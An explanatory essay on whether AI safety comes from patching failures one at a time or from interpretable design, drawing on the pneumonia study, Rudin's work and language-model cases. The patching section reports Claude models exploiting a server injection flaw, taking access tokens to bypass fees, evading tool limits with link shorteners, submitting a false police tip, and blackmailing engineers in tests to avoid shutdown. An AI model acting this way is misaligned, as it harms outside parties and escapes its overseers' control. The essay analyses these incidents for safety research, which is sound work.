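# Fixing AI failures one by one or building interpretable systems from the start

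## What it means to patch an AI system and to build an interpretable one

AI developers make their systems safer mostly by finding failures and fixing them one at a time. Each fix, called a patch, is meant to stop one observed failure or one kind of failure. Developers can patch a system by training the model further, adding a filter, writing a new instruction or editing the model itself. Some researchers think this leaves the worst problems untouched, because developers can't patch failures they haven't noticed. These researchers want models designed from the start so that people can read their workings. The disagreement is older than today's language models, and one of its standard examples comes from a medical study of the 1990s.

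### The pneumonia study

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. The researchers compared many methods of machine learning, in which a computer fits a model to past cases instead of following rules that a person wrote. Neural networks, which pass data through layers of simple adjustable units, were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older statistical method that adds up weighted factors. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor; 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.) On a second dataset the networks led by only about 0.02.

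Another method in the comparison produced if-then rules. It was less accurate, but the researchers could read what it had learned, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight into hospital, often into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds, in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, that they probably also noticed breathing trouble sooner and sought help earlier. But the rule was dangerous as a guide to whom to send home, because the low death rate depended on the care that a model using the rule would advise against.

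The neural networks had learned from the same data, so the researchers assumed they had picked up the same pattern. The researchers could have patched the networks by retraining without the asthmatics, dropping the asthma variable, or relabeling the asthmatics in the data as if they had died. They rejected the networks anyway, because the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody could identify. Caruana and colleagues give pregnancy as a possible example. If pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, a network could learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home. The project went ahead with logistic regression, which had learned the same thing about asthma, but as one visible weight that the researchers could change from negative to positive, or to zero.

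This caution meant using a less accurate model. With an AUC 0.09 lower, it puts noticeably more patients in the wrong order of risk, and ordinary misjudgements can kill patients just as hidden patterns can.

### The additive model

Two decades later Caruana and colleagues went back to the second dataset, which had 14,199 patients, 1,542 of whom had died, and 46 facts about each. They fitted a generalized additive model, a method that the statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani proposed in 1986, and added terms for pairs of factors. Its formula is short:

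score = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fⱼ is a curve, learned from the data, that gives the number of points one factor adds to or subtracts from a patient's risk score. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of factors, such as age and cancer, and can be drawn as a coloured map. The baseline β₀ is the same for every patient. The score is in log odds, so the probability of death is 1/(1 + e^−score). About one patient in ten dies, so the baseline is about −2.197, which converts to a probability of 0.1. A fever above 41.5°C adds a point or more, and one point raises an otherwise average patient's probability of death from 0.1 to about 0.23. The model has 56 of these terms, and a doctor can check any prediction by adding up its parts.

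The additive model reached an AUC of 0.857 on this dataset, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for the best of the less readable methods tested alongside it, so its readability did not reduce performance here. But all the methods had performed similarly on this dataset, so the result leaves open whether an additive model would have matched the networks on the other one, where logistic regression was far behind them.

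The asthma pattern appeared again, this time as a plotted curve. A doctor can repair it by deleting the asthma term or by redrawing the curve so that asthma adds risk. Each term averages zero across the training patients, so deleting one does not raise or lower the predictions overall. Caruana warns against the more obvious repair of removing the asthma column from the data. Retraining the model without that column shifts the curves of correlated variables, which could then carry part of the pattern.

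The curves also showed two patterns that the rule learner had not found: a history of chest pain and chronic lung disease both appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, and wanted further investigation before anyone edited those terms. Caruana believes that the networks of the 1990s had learned these patterns too. If he is right, a team that patched asthma and then deployed a network would have unknowingly put other patients at risk. His inference assumes that two different methods trained on the same data find the same patterns.

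### How developers train a language model

A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is also a neural network, though a far larger one. It turns text into numbers and passes them through many layers of units, or "neurons". Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight. In pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

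The resulting base model can continue a text but is not yet a dependable assistant. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check. Anthropic (2026) says this stage aims to make its model Claude Mythos 5 an assistant whose behaviour fits a written "constitution" of values. Finally, the developer builds the model into a product with standing instructions, tools such as web search, and filters.

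Nobody writes down how the model should work out an answer. "You're sort of growing it," Alex Mallen of the safety organisation Redwood Research told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses a similar phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built".

A developer can print out every weight in a language model, but the numbers have no labels. The asthma curve in the pneumonia model has a plain meaning because a person supplied a column of data with that name. Nobody named the activations, which are the quantities in the middle of a language model. A single unit often responds to several unrelated things, a property that researchers call polysemanticity, so a reader learns little from knowing that the unit is active. Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the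 strategies its models learn "arrive inscrutable to us".

### Where a patch can act

A harmless failure at OpenAI shows several points where a developer can intervene. In November 2025 the company found that its models were mentioning goblins more often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company eventually traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. A reward signal meant to encourage that personality had favoured answers that mentioned creatures, and the habit had then spread to answers given without the personality.

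OpenAI withdrew the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added an instruction for that model's version in Codex, a coding tool. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes the instruction: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, racoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", or other creatures, unless the user's query really calls for them.

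Changing the data or the reward alters what a model learns, but takes effect only in the next round of training. An instruction works immediately without changing the weights. OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction from Codex for users who want to restore the goblin references. Instructions can also give a model information it lacks. For example, Willison (2026) reproduces a notice to Claude about a service interruption that happened after its training data ended.

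Further training changes an existing model's weights without starting over. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies it as a remedy for models that had blackmailed engineers in fictional test scenarios to avoid being shut down.

A filter leaves the model unchanged and checks what goes in or comes out. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5 but adds classifiers, programs that detect topics such as cybersecurity and biology. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, the request goes to a less capable model and the user gets a notice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 versions describes the same arrangement.

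Developers can also intervene inside the model. While it runs, they can add a steering vector, which is a list of numbers, to its activations to push its output in a chosen direction. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic at first named steering vectors as one of the ways Fable 5 would, without telling users, give weaker help with building advanced AI, and that it has since modified this policy. Work that Anthropic presents on its Alignment Science Blog confines knowledge with dangerous uses to separate modules, which developers can switch on or off. The switch works as a patch, but developers have to plan for it before training begins.

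### Two kinds of interpretability

Post-hoc interpretability means working out what a model does after it has been trained without regard to explaining it. Some methods vary the input and track how the output changes, while others examine the model's activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a method in which one copy of a language model turns an activation into an English description, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training favours descriptions that make the rebuilding succeed. The descriptions are easy to read, but some are false and mention details that never occurred in the input text, so Anthropic looks for support from independent methods before it fully trusts a finding.

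A model is interpretable by design when its developers built and trained it so that the parts people read produce the output. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) offer a test for this. The readable parts must be used in the computation, so that changing one of them changes the output. The asthma curve passes because redrawing it moves every asthmatic's score by exactly the amount of the change. An English description of an activation fails because the model reached its answer without the description, so a researcher could rewrite all of it without changing the answer.

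People must also be able to understand the part in question, since every weight in an ordinary network lies on the path too. This requirement is less precise. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that no single definition can serve every field. She writes that an interpretable model is usually "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what experts know about the subject, and she describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones. Designs for language models vary along this spectrum. Some force each prediction through a layer of named human concepts, called a concept bottleneck, while others let some information bypass the readable layer to preserve performance.

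Interpretable models can be complex. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model, with more than 4,000 terms, to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. No doctor will read every term, but for any one patient a doctor can sort the terms by how much each adds to the risk, and in practice fewer than 100 tend to matter. The model's AUC of 0.783 was level with that of the best uninterpretable method in the comparison.

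Being able to read a model does not prove that it is safe. A formal proof of safety would show mathematically that a system's outputs stay within stated limits for every input of some class, and the pneumonia model had no such proof. Anyone could see the asthma pattern in it, but recognising the danger took medical knowledge. Whether the pattern is an error depends on how the model is used. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths could rightly keep it, because asthmatics who get the usual care do die less often. Reading the curves also does not establish what causes them. The risk curve jumps at about age 67, and Caruana and his colleagues could only guess that the reason was retirement or a change of insurance.

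### Three positions and four questions

Defenders of patching hold that a system in a given use fails in a limited number of recurring ways, called failure modes, and that finding and fixing these reduces the residual risk (the chance and severity of the remaining harm) to an acceptable level. Advocates of interpretability by design hold that the undiscovered failures are the dangerous ones, so safety requires models built so that people can read how they work. A third group would combine inspection of finished models with layered safeguards, which are several imperfect protections that may each catch what another misses. Developers are already adopting layered safeguards under the name of defence in depth, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

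Supporters of the two approaches disagree on four questions. The first is whether anyone can list the ways an AI system fails, at least for a use with fixed tasks, tools and users. The second is whether a fix lasts and carries over to cases its makers never tried. The third is whether developers can build a model that is interpretable by design and still as capable as the ones people now rely on. The fourth is whether being able to read such a model would make it safe.

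## The case for finding and fixing failures one at a time

Defenders of patching want AI developers to do what software companies have long done: release a product, learn how it fails and correct it. OpenAI calls its version of this approach "iterative deployment." The company learns from each release how people use and misuse a model, and applies those lessons to the next one. Much of the difficulty is in learning how a model fails, before anyone can correct it.

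### From a failure to a fix

The work starts with tests before release. A language model does the same task slightly differently each time, so one clean run proves little. Park (2026), in *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, a Korean summary of an Anthropic report, explains that the company runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times. The repetition gives an average score and also brings out rare behaviour. If a failure occurs in a fraction p of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in n runs is

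1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A thousand test runs have a 63% chance of exposing a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs, but only a 0.1% chance of exposing one that occurs once in a million. Users of a popular model run it millions of times, so they will probably encounter the rarer failure before its developer does. They also try things that no tester thought of.

Someone then has to notice the failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how easily a developer can miss one. The company had searched about 141,000 transcripts, step-by-step records of what a model did, for cases in which Claude broke into outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. It found three and disclosed them in July 2026. But the search, which relied on AI agents, missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering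 records for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

Next, engineers try to make the failure happen again. If they can't, they can't tell whether a later fix worked or the failure just didn't come up. They also look for the cause, which may lie partly outside the model. All four break-ins happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected the tests to the real internet. Correcting the mistake would prevent a repeat in those tests, but it would not change what Claude does when it has evidence that a supposed simulation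 is real.

Sometimes the first response to a failure is to pause testing or training. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that after the July disclosures, the company paused outside cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own tests and some training. More lasting fixes change the model or its surroundings.

After a fix, developers rerun the tests for older failures, because a new fix can undo an earlier one. This is called regression testing. Anthropic, for example, keeps testing its Claude models for blackmail in fictional scenarios, an older failure. According to The Jerusalem Post, the models stopped doing this in tests from Haiku 4.5 onwards, but Anthropic still treats the wider problem as unsolved.

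Monitoring reveals the next failures to fix. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for a model aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Why its defenders trust the method

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (Barak, 2025) sets out much of the reasoning. Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, writes for himself rather than his employer and deliberately omits most hedges. He expects future systems to be, to a significant extent, scaled-up versions of current ones. If so, developers can test safety techniques on today's models and expect much of what they learn to carry over. The same assumption makes him doubt any safety approach that shows no sign of working now.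 That standard gives patches an initial advantage over redesigns, because developers can apply patches to the models people already use.

Much of this case depends on that assumption. A stronger model might behave well in tests because it can recognise them, and lessons from weaker models could then be falsely reassuring.

Barak also thinks detection matters more than prevention where the danger is greatest. He cites his former colleague Butler Lampson's remark that an alarm protects a house from burglars better than a lock. Someone seeking help with a weapon needs to get past a model's refusals only once, but has to escape detection on every query. A monitor can also have a lower threshold than a refusal rule, because a false alarm takes up an investigator's time but the innocent user still gets an answer. A developer who monitors real use may discover a new kind of risk before it causes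 large-scale damage.

Anthropic gives a more practical reason for collecting individual failures. Its researchers study cases in which an agent (a model that carries out tasks with tools) alters records, hides a code change or mislabels a transcript, and they call these cases "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models". An engineer can measure how often an agent hides a code change and build a safeguard against it, but can't test for "misalignment" in general.

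Barak disagrees with people who say nobody can make a system safe without understanding it. He replies that we already do so with companies and large computer programs, by holding them to specifications, regulations and contracts. He suspects that the algorithms inside AI systems are messy, so a description simple enough to read would fail too often for safety work, where he wants something that holds in 99.999% of cases. He would still use interpretability for diagnosis, such as checking which of two training methods leads to more deception. But his comparison with companies also partly supports looking inside AI systems, because when a company breaks the rules, investigators question its staff and read its files.

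AI can also speed up the loop of finding and fixing failures. If a person had spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed, the job would have taken more than 75 working years. Developers have also begun to use AI agents to search for repairs. Barak welcomes such help but rejects building an AI scientist first and leaving safety to it. He argues that companies will already be using AI agents in high-stakes settings by the time such a system exists. He also doesn't expect a single brilliant insight, and a discovery is of little use without a way to put it into practice. For example, researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for computing digital fingerprints of files, in 1996. Practical attacks appeared in 2004, and many systems still used it as late as 2020.

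Defenders who think failure modes are limited in number expect repairs to outpace them eventually. The most optimistic version of this view is that safety needs no special effort, because customers will pay for it as the stakes rise. Barak sees some truth in this but doesn't accept it, because markets and institutions adapt more slowly than AI improves. He wants several layers of protection and a fixed, sufficiently high share of computing power for safety. He also concedes that nobody yet knows how to make a model follow its specification reliably enough for dangerous uses. Anthropic likewise acknowledges that alignment training, meaning training a model to behave as its developer intends, is not yet enough by itself. Both consider finding and fixing failures indispensable but would not rely on fixes to the model alone.

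### What made flying safe

Commercial aviation is the obvious precedent for learning from failures. Barak puts its record at about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, and says deaths per passenger-kilometre took 50 years to fall by roughly a factor of 100. That is an average decline of about 9% a year, which looks more like the effect of many repairs than of one breakthrough.

Several conditions helped aviation fix its failures one at a time. A crash is hard to overlook, and investigators can often recover flight recorders that show what the aircraft and crew were doing. A crash may kill everyone on board, but the rest of the industry survives and can learn from it. Airlines also fly the same design for decades, so fixing a flaw in it protects passengers on many later flights.

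Barak himself thinks AI is a harder case than aviation. He compares the progress from GPT-2, an OpenAI model of 2019, to human-level AI with going from bicycles to spaceships in about a decade. By the time developers learn a lesson about one model, they may already be training a very different one. Airlines can also track a single outcome, whether the plane landed safely, while a general-purpose AI can go wrong in as many ways as people can when they use their intelligence. Many of these failures are hard to notice, because a false statement or an unauthorised request can look normal to whoever receives it.

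The method also works only if humanity can survive each failure and learn from it. Barak argues that humanity probably can survive them. He thinks the harm an uncontrolled AI could do depends on its power relative to others, so humanity could withstand even a superintelligent one as long as well-behaved systems command more resources. Readers who expect one system to pull far ahead of the rest have much less reason to trust this method.

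### The tip to the Philadelphia police

On the night of July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model was in an automated test, where it had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then perform them. One page was about a murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" nearby, although the page didn't describe the killer. It left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

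The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7 or 8 (accounts differ). The police called the delay "unacceptable". The tip had gone to spam and never reached an investigator. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the website's records only after Anthropic told them about it.

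The delay came partly from the order in which Anthropic searched. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes a review that began in July with cybersecurity tests in which Claude was supposed to have no internet access. Anthropic later added tests that deliberately allowed access. In those tests, it first looked for incidents as serious as the break-ins, and looked for milder ones only when it found none. Starting with the most serious incidents makes sense for a company that fears them most, but it meant that a false statement to the police went unread for more than two months.

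The company published this case and others on October 9. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, bypassing a token or a fee to reach data, and using link shorteners to evade a tool's limits.

In the most technical case, Claude Mythos Preview was working on a scientific analysis and needed a tool hosted by a university, but couldn't reach it. The model found a script on the university's server that returned any file a visitor asked for, and used it to copy the script's own code. It found an injection flaw in that code, which let visitors send text that the server would run as a command. The model then used the flaw to run its own commands on the server.

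Claude Mythos 5 bypassed restrictions to take data. It found working access tokens, which serve as passwords, in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to send requests directly to the map's server. While helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, it also took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee.

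In another case, a model filled in a real form when a practice form would not open. Several models also used free link-shortening services when they ran into a limit on the length of web addresses. Anthropic's staff noticed the shortened addresses before the operator of one such service, da.gd, reported them.

Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't finish a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping". The behavior probably comes from reinforcement learning. If a training exercise has a loophole, the model can earn its reward by exploiting it, which researchers call reward hacking. A model that has learned that workarounds earn rewards may go on to use them elsewhere. Anthropic looks for reward hacking during training and filters it out, but uses tests to find the cases it misses.

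The police tip doesn't fit this explanation well. No restriction was blocking the model, and Anthropic thinks it was only producing example content for the task. Haiku 4.5 was also the first Claude model to get a perfect score on the blackmail tests. That training may well have worked as intended, but the tests didn't involve harmless-looking web forms.

### One case or a whole class

The narrowest of Anthropic's responses is to write better instructions. Park reports that the company thinks it might have avoided some of the failures by stating which sites a model could use and what it could do there. A rule against submitting forms would probably have stopped the police tip. But people give AI agents vague tasks every day, so Anthropic can't count on good instructions outside its own tests.

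It also built a tool to block such actions, and in trials the tool stopped every case in the report. That shows the tool works on failures its makers already knew about. A harder trial would use workarounds they hadn't seen while building it.

Anthropic is also changing its training, which could in principle address the whole class of failures, because a model that had learned to stop at barriers would stop even at those no engineer had listed. The October report announces this change but gives no results.

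As its broadest measure, Anthropic immediately switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It also moved some public tests offline or stopped running them, and began moving its internal agents onto centrally managed systems with stronger containment. Without internet access, a model under test can't submit a false tip or misuse a stranger's server, whatever the cause of the behaviour. But cutting off access doesn't change the model itself, and the restriction doesn't apply to customers who connect Claude to the web.

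Keeping the web connection off also makes the next failure harder to find. Most of the cases came from tests that ask a model to look things up on the live web, and Park notes that developers can't realistically imitate such tasks offline. While the connection is off, Anthropic has to look for this kind of failure in how its staff and customers use Claude, or in imitations of the web that may not provoke it.

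Outsiders can't yet judge how well the repairs work. Rijo points out that Anthropic investigated itself and didn't report how many incidents occurred or in what share of runs. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, quoted by Bot Mutiny, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification". Without a rate from before the changes, a lower count next year could mean that Claude has improved, or only that Anthropic ran fewer tests on the open web.

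## The case for building interpretable systems from the start

Claude Haiku 4.5 got a perfect score on Anthropic's blackmail tests but later sent the police a false tip through a web form. Advocates of interpretability by design expect such surprises whenever developers try to make a system safe by fixing the failures they find, and they fear that some will be much worse.

Advocates of building interpretable systems argue that a test reveals only the failures that somebody thought to look for or happened to notice. Inspecting the finished model might reveal others, but an explanation that researchers fit after training may not describe what the model does. A good test score doesn't show how a model works either, because equally accurate models can work in very different ways. Advocates therefore conclude that if people need to understand a model, its developers must make interpretability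 a requirement during training.

These premises come from different authors. Caruana and colleagues raised the worry about tests because pneumonia networks might have learned other patterns as dangerous as the one about asthma. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued against after-the-fact explanations and did much to develop the point about equally accurate models. Guide Labs, which builds interpretable language models, applied both points to such models and drew the conclusion about training.

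The premise about tests is a little too strong, because tests on realistic tasks can turn up failures that nobody imagined, as Anthropic's did. But they sample present conditions. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone who picks a model by its test score assumes that future cases will resemble the test cases and that the data contain no errors. Rudin gives the example of a network for detecting pneumonia, which its researchers found was picking up the word "portable" on X-ray images. The word identifies the type of machine and has nothing to do with the patient's lungs. Such a network could score well in one hospital and do badly after the hospital bought new equipment. Rudin concedes, though, that an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed this flaw too.

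### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin is mainly concerned with explanations that take the form of a second, simpler model built to imitate the original. She argues that if the imitation matched the original in every case, nobody would need the original, so a useful imitation must differ from it in some cases. An imitation that agrees with the original in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and a user looking at a single decision can't tell which kind of case it is.

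An imitation can also match a model's answers while calculating them differently. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only factors such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. If so, a model that includes race could reproduce many of the scores without describing how COMPAS calculates them.

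Rudin goes too far in concluding that explanations "must be wrong", because a statement can leave out most of a model and still be true. For instance, she reports that COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge. That fact would be accurate and useful to a judge who knew nothing else about the score. Her argument is much stronger against imitations of a whole model than against single claims that someone can check.

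Her own remedy is to replace the black box. An algorithm called CORELS searched the data for short lists of rules and produced one that predicts an arrest within two years for three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

On data from Broward County, Florida, this list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. A longer form also creates more chances for error. If a clerk has a 1% chance of mistyping each entry, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

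COMPAS is a black box mostly because its owner keeps it secret. Based on its documentation, Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it, without any new training method. She has proposed banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs as well. A milder version of her proposal would require sellers of black boxes to report how well interpretable alternatives perform.

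For decisions about bail or loans, Rudin wants people to be able to follow every step from the facts to the score. Whether this is possible without losing accuracy depends on how many different models perform well on the data.

### Many good models for the same data

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman pointed out that for many datasets, many quite different models are about equally accurate. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one killing.

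Rudin and colleagues show the effect in a set of credit records that the scoring company FICO released for a competition. They trained seven kinds of model to predict who would default on a loan. Average accuracy ranged from 69.7% to 73.8%. An interpretable additive model was the most accurate, and an eight-layer neural network reached 72.2%. Most of the differences were about the size of the variation between test runs. They then scrambled one variable at a time to see how much worse each model became. Scrambling an outside estimate of the applicant's risk increased the error measure by 18% for a model made of decision trees, but by only 1% for the additive model. Scrambling the share of revolving credit in use increased it by 23% for logistic regression and had no effect on the additive model.

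A lender could not have guessed any of this from the accuracy figures alone. An explanation of one model would also have been a poor guide to another equally accurate model for the same task. This finding weakens Caruana's inference that the pneumonia networks had learned the same patterns as the readable models.

Rudin also draws a hopeful conclusion from the effect, which is that if many models are good, some of them are probably simple. The mathematical argument uses the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best. It assumes that each complex model has a simpler one within a distance δ, where distance measures how much two models differ as functions. If N separate balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set, each contains at least one simpler model, so the set contains at least N models that are both simple and accurate. *On the Existence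 of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows that this works when simple models can approximate complex ones closely and the Rashomon set is large.

Noise in the data tends to increase the number of models that predict about equally well. When two borrowers with identical records can have different outcomes, no model can predict both correctly, and the data give little reason to prefer one reasonable model to another. Extra complexity then mostly fits chance patterns in the training data. Data on loans, crime and much of medicine are noisy in this way.

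Images are different, as Rudin acknowledges in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), because there is no randomness in whether a given picture contains a chair. She puts language in the same group and accepts that very complex neural networks dominate both fields. Language fits less well there, since many different words can follow the same sentence, but nobody has a short list of rules that can do what a language model does, and her theorem gives no reason to expect one.

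By August 2026 Rudin had a successful research programme, but it did not extend to language models. In the AIhub interview *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she describes a sign in mammograms, found with radiologists, that can predict cancer years ahead. According to its introduction, her algorithms already predict seizures. She accepts black boxes where little is at stake or where a person can correct the output, such as an outline of an organ on a scan. But she says "we currently have no idea" how to make large language models interpretable, because researchers don't know what "interpretable" should mean for such models.

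### What ordinary training leaves out

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at Guide Labs (2026) argue that after-the-fact explanations fail for the same reason. Ordinary training rewards a model only for predicting text, not for dividing its activations into meaningful units or responding sensibly when part of the input is missing. Yet explanation methods assume that some such structure exists and try to recover it.

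A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a topic in a model's activations. It may succeed even if the model never uses that information. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations down into a large dictionary of features, few of which are active at once. Training it from different random starting values can produce different dictionaries. Researchers can also delete a word from the input and measure how the output changes, but if the training data had no such gaps, the change may reflect only the strangeness of the input. A model's written reasoning may also be plausible without having produced the answer.

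Madsen and colleagues raise another problem, the Rashomon effect. Even a faithful explanation describes only the model produced by one training run, and an equally accurate model could yield a contradictory explanation of the same answer. They therefore want developers to choose the readable parts in advance, including the list of concepts, and keep them the same across training runs.

Their definition has five conditions. The readable quantities must take part in producing the output. An explanation must predict the effect of changing one of them before anyone makes the change. The change must be of a kind that training prepared the model for. The human descriptions must be accurate. And the readable quantities must account for at least a stated share of the output, with the rest reported as unexplained. The condition about prediction is

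|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

where ℓ is the model's score for a possible next word, Δℓ is the change that actually occurs, Δ̂ℓ is the change that the explanation predicts, and ξ is the permitted error.

A model can meet the numerical conditions and still mislead the people interpreting it. Madsen and colleagues imagine a quantity labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. An engineer could predict exactly how changing this quantity would affect the output without knowing that gender was involved.

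Guide Labs asks for less than Rudin does. It wants users to be able to find out which words of the input mattered, which concepts contributed to an answer and which training texts resemble that answer. The company explicitly does not claim that people can understand the whole model. In 2026 it presented Steerling-8B, a language model it trained to meet these conditions.

The weak point in the argument is the step from "training doesn't guarantee this structure" to "developers must train for it". A model may develop some readable structure because it helps with prediction. Researchers can also apply much of the definition to an ordinary model by changing a quantity inside it and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. Gao and colleagues accept that such experiments make after-the-fact explanations more faithful where researchers try them, but they object that the findings are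 too detailed to combine easily into an account of the model's overall behaviour. How much that matters depends on whether safety requires such an account or only reliable answers to a few specific questions.

### Building from understood parts

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, wants researchers to make safe AI from components and ways of combining them that people already understand. In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) called the phrase "making AI safe" a trap because it suggests that AI systems simply arrive, like an alien spaceship, and researchers must then make them harmless.

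Russell calls this well-founded AI. In the slides for *Safe AI* (2023), he suggests basing it on probabilistic programming languages. A program in such a language contains explicit assumptions about how events come about and calculates probabilities from them. Engineers would then derive the properties of the whole system from its parts, as they do for a nuclear power plant. People would have to be able to read both the components and the rules for joining them, which is a stricter requirement than having a readable layer inside a neural network.

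Defenders of patching cite aviation as an industry that learned from crashes, while Russell emphasizes that engineers understand aeroplanes. He imagines an industry that instead bred ever larger birds to carry passengers. The regulator would refuse to certify the birds because they ate passengers or dropped them in the ocean during tests. Real aviation did learn from crashes, but investigators could turn a crash into a repair partly because engineers knew what each part was supposed to do.

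In the same talk, Russell proposed formal oracles, systems whose only job is to choose the next valid step in a mathematical argument. He thinks these would be fairly easy to prove safe, because they could report only true consequences of what people gave them. For well-founded AI more broadly, he named programming tools but no finished system that could replace a language model.

The company Conjecture proposed building AI systems that reason in ways people recognize. Its plan in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) was to build "predictably boundable systems" first and leave fully aligned general AI for later. *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* describes the goal as a system "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". A person would have to be able to follow how such a system reached its answer and know the limits of what it could do. Conjecture withheld most technical details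 because it thought other companies were racing to build the most powerful systems they could, so outsiders had little to evaluate.

The programme later came to look more like software engineering. Conjecture describes on its product page training language models for narrow tasks, using them sparingly and assembling systems from components. In December 2024 it published a roadmap for what it now called "Cognitive Software". According to Wikipedia, co-founder Connor Leahy led the company until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, which campaigns against the risk of extinction from superintelligent AI.

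In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Russell, proposed "guaranteed safe AI", which puts the readable parts outside the AI. It calls for a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the AI's actions will meet the specification in that model. The AI could remain an opaque network, but experts would have to be able to examine the world model and the specification, and to check the proof. Dalrymple was already leading a similar programme at the time, Safeguarded AI, at ARIA, a British research funding agency.

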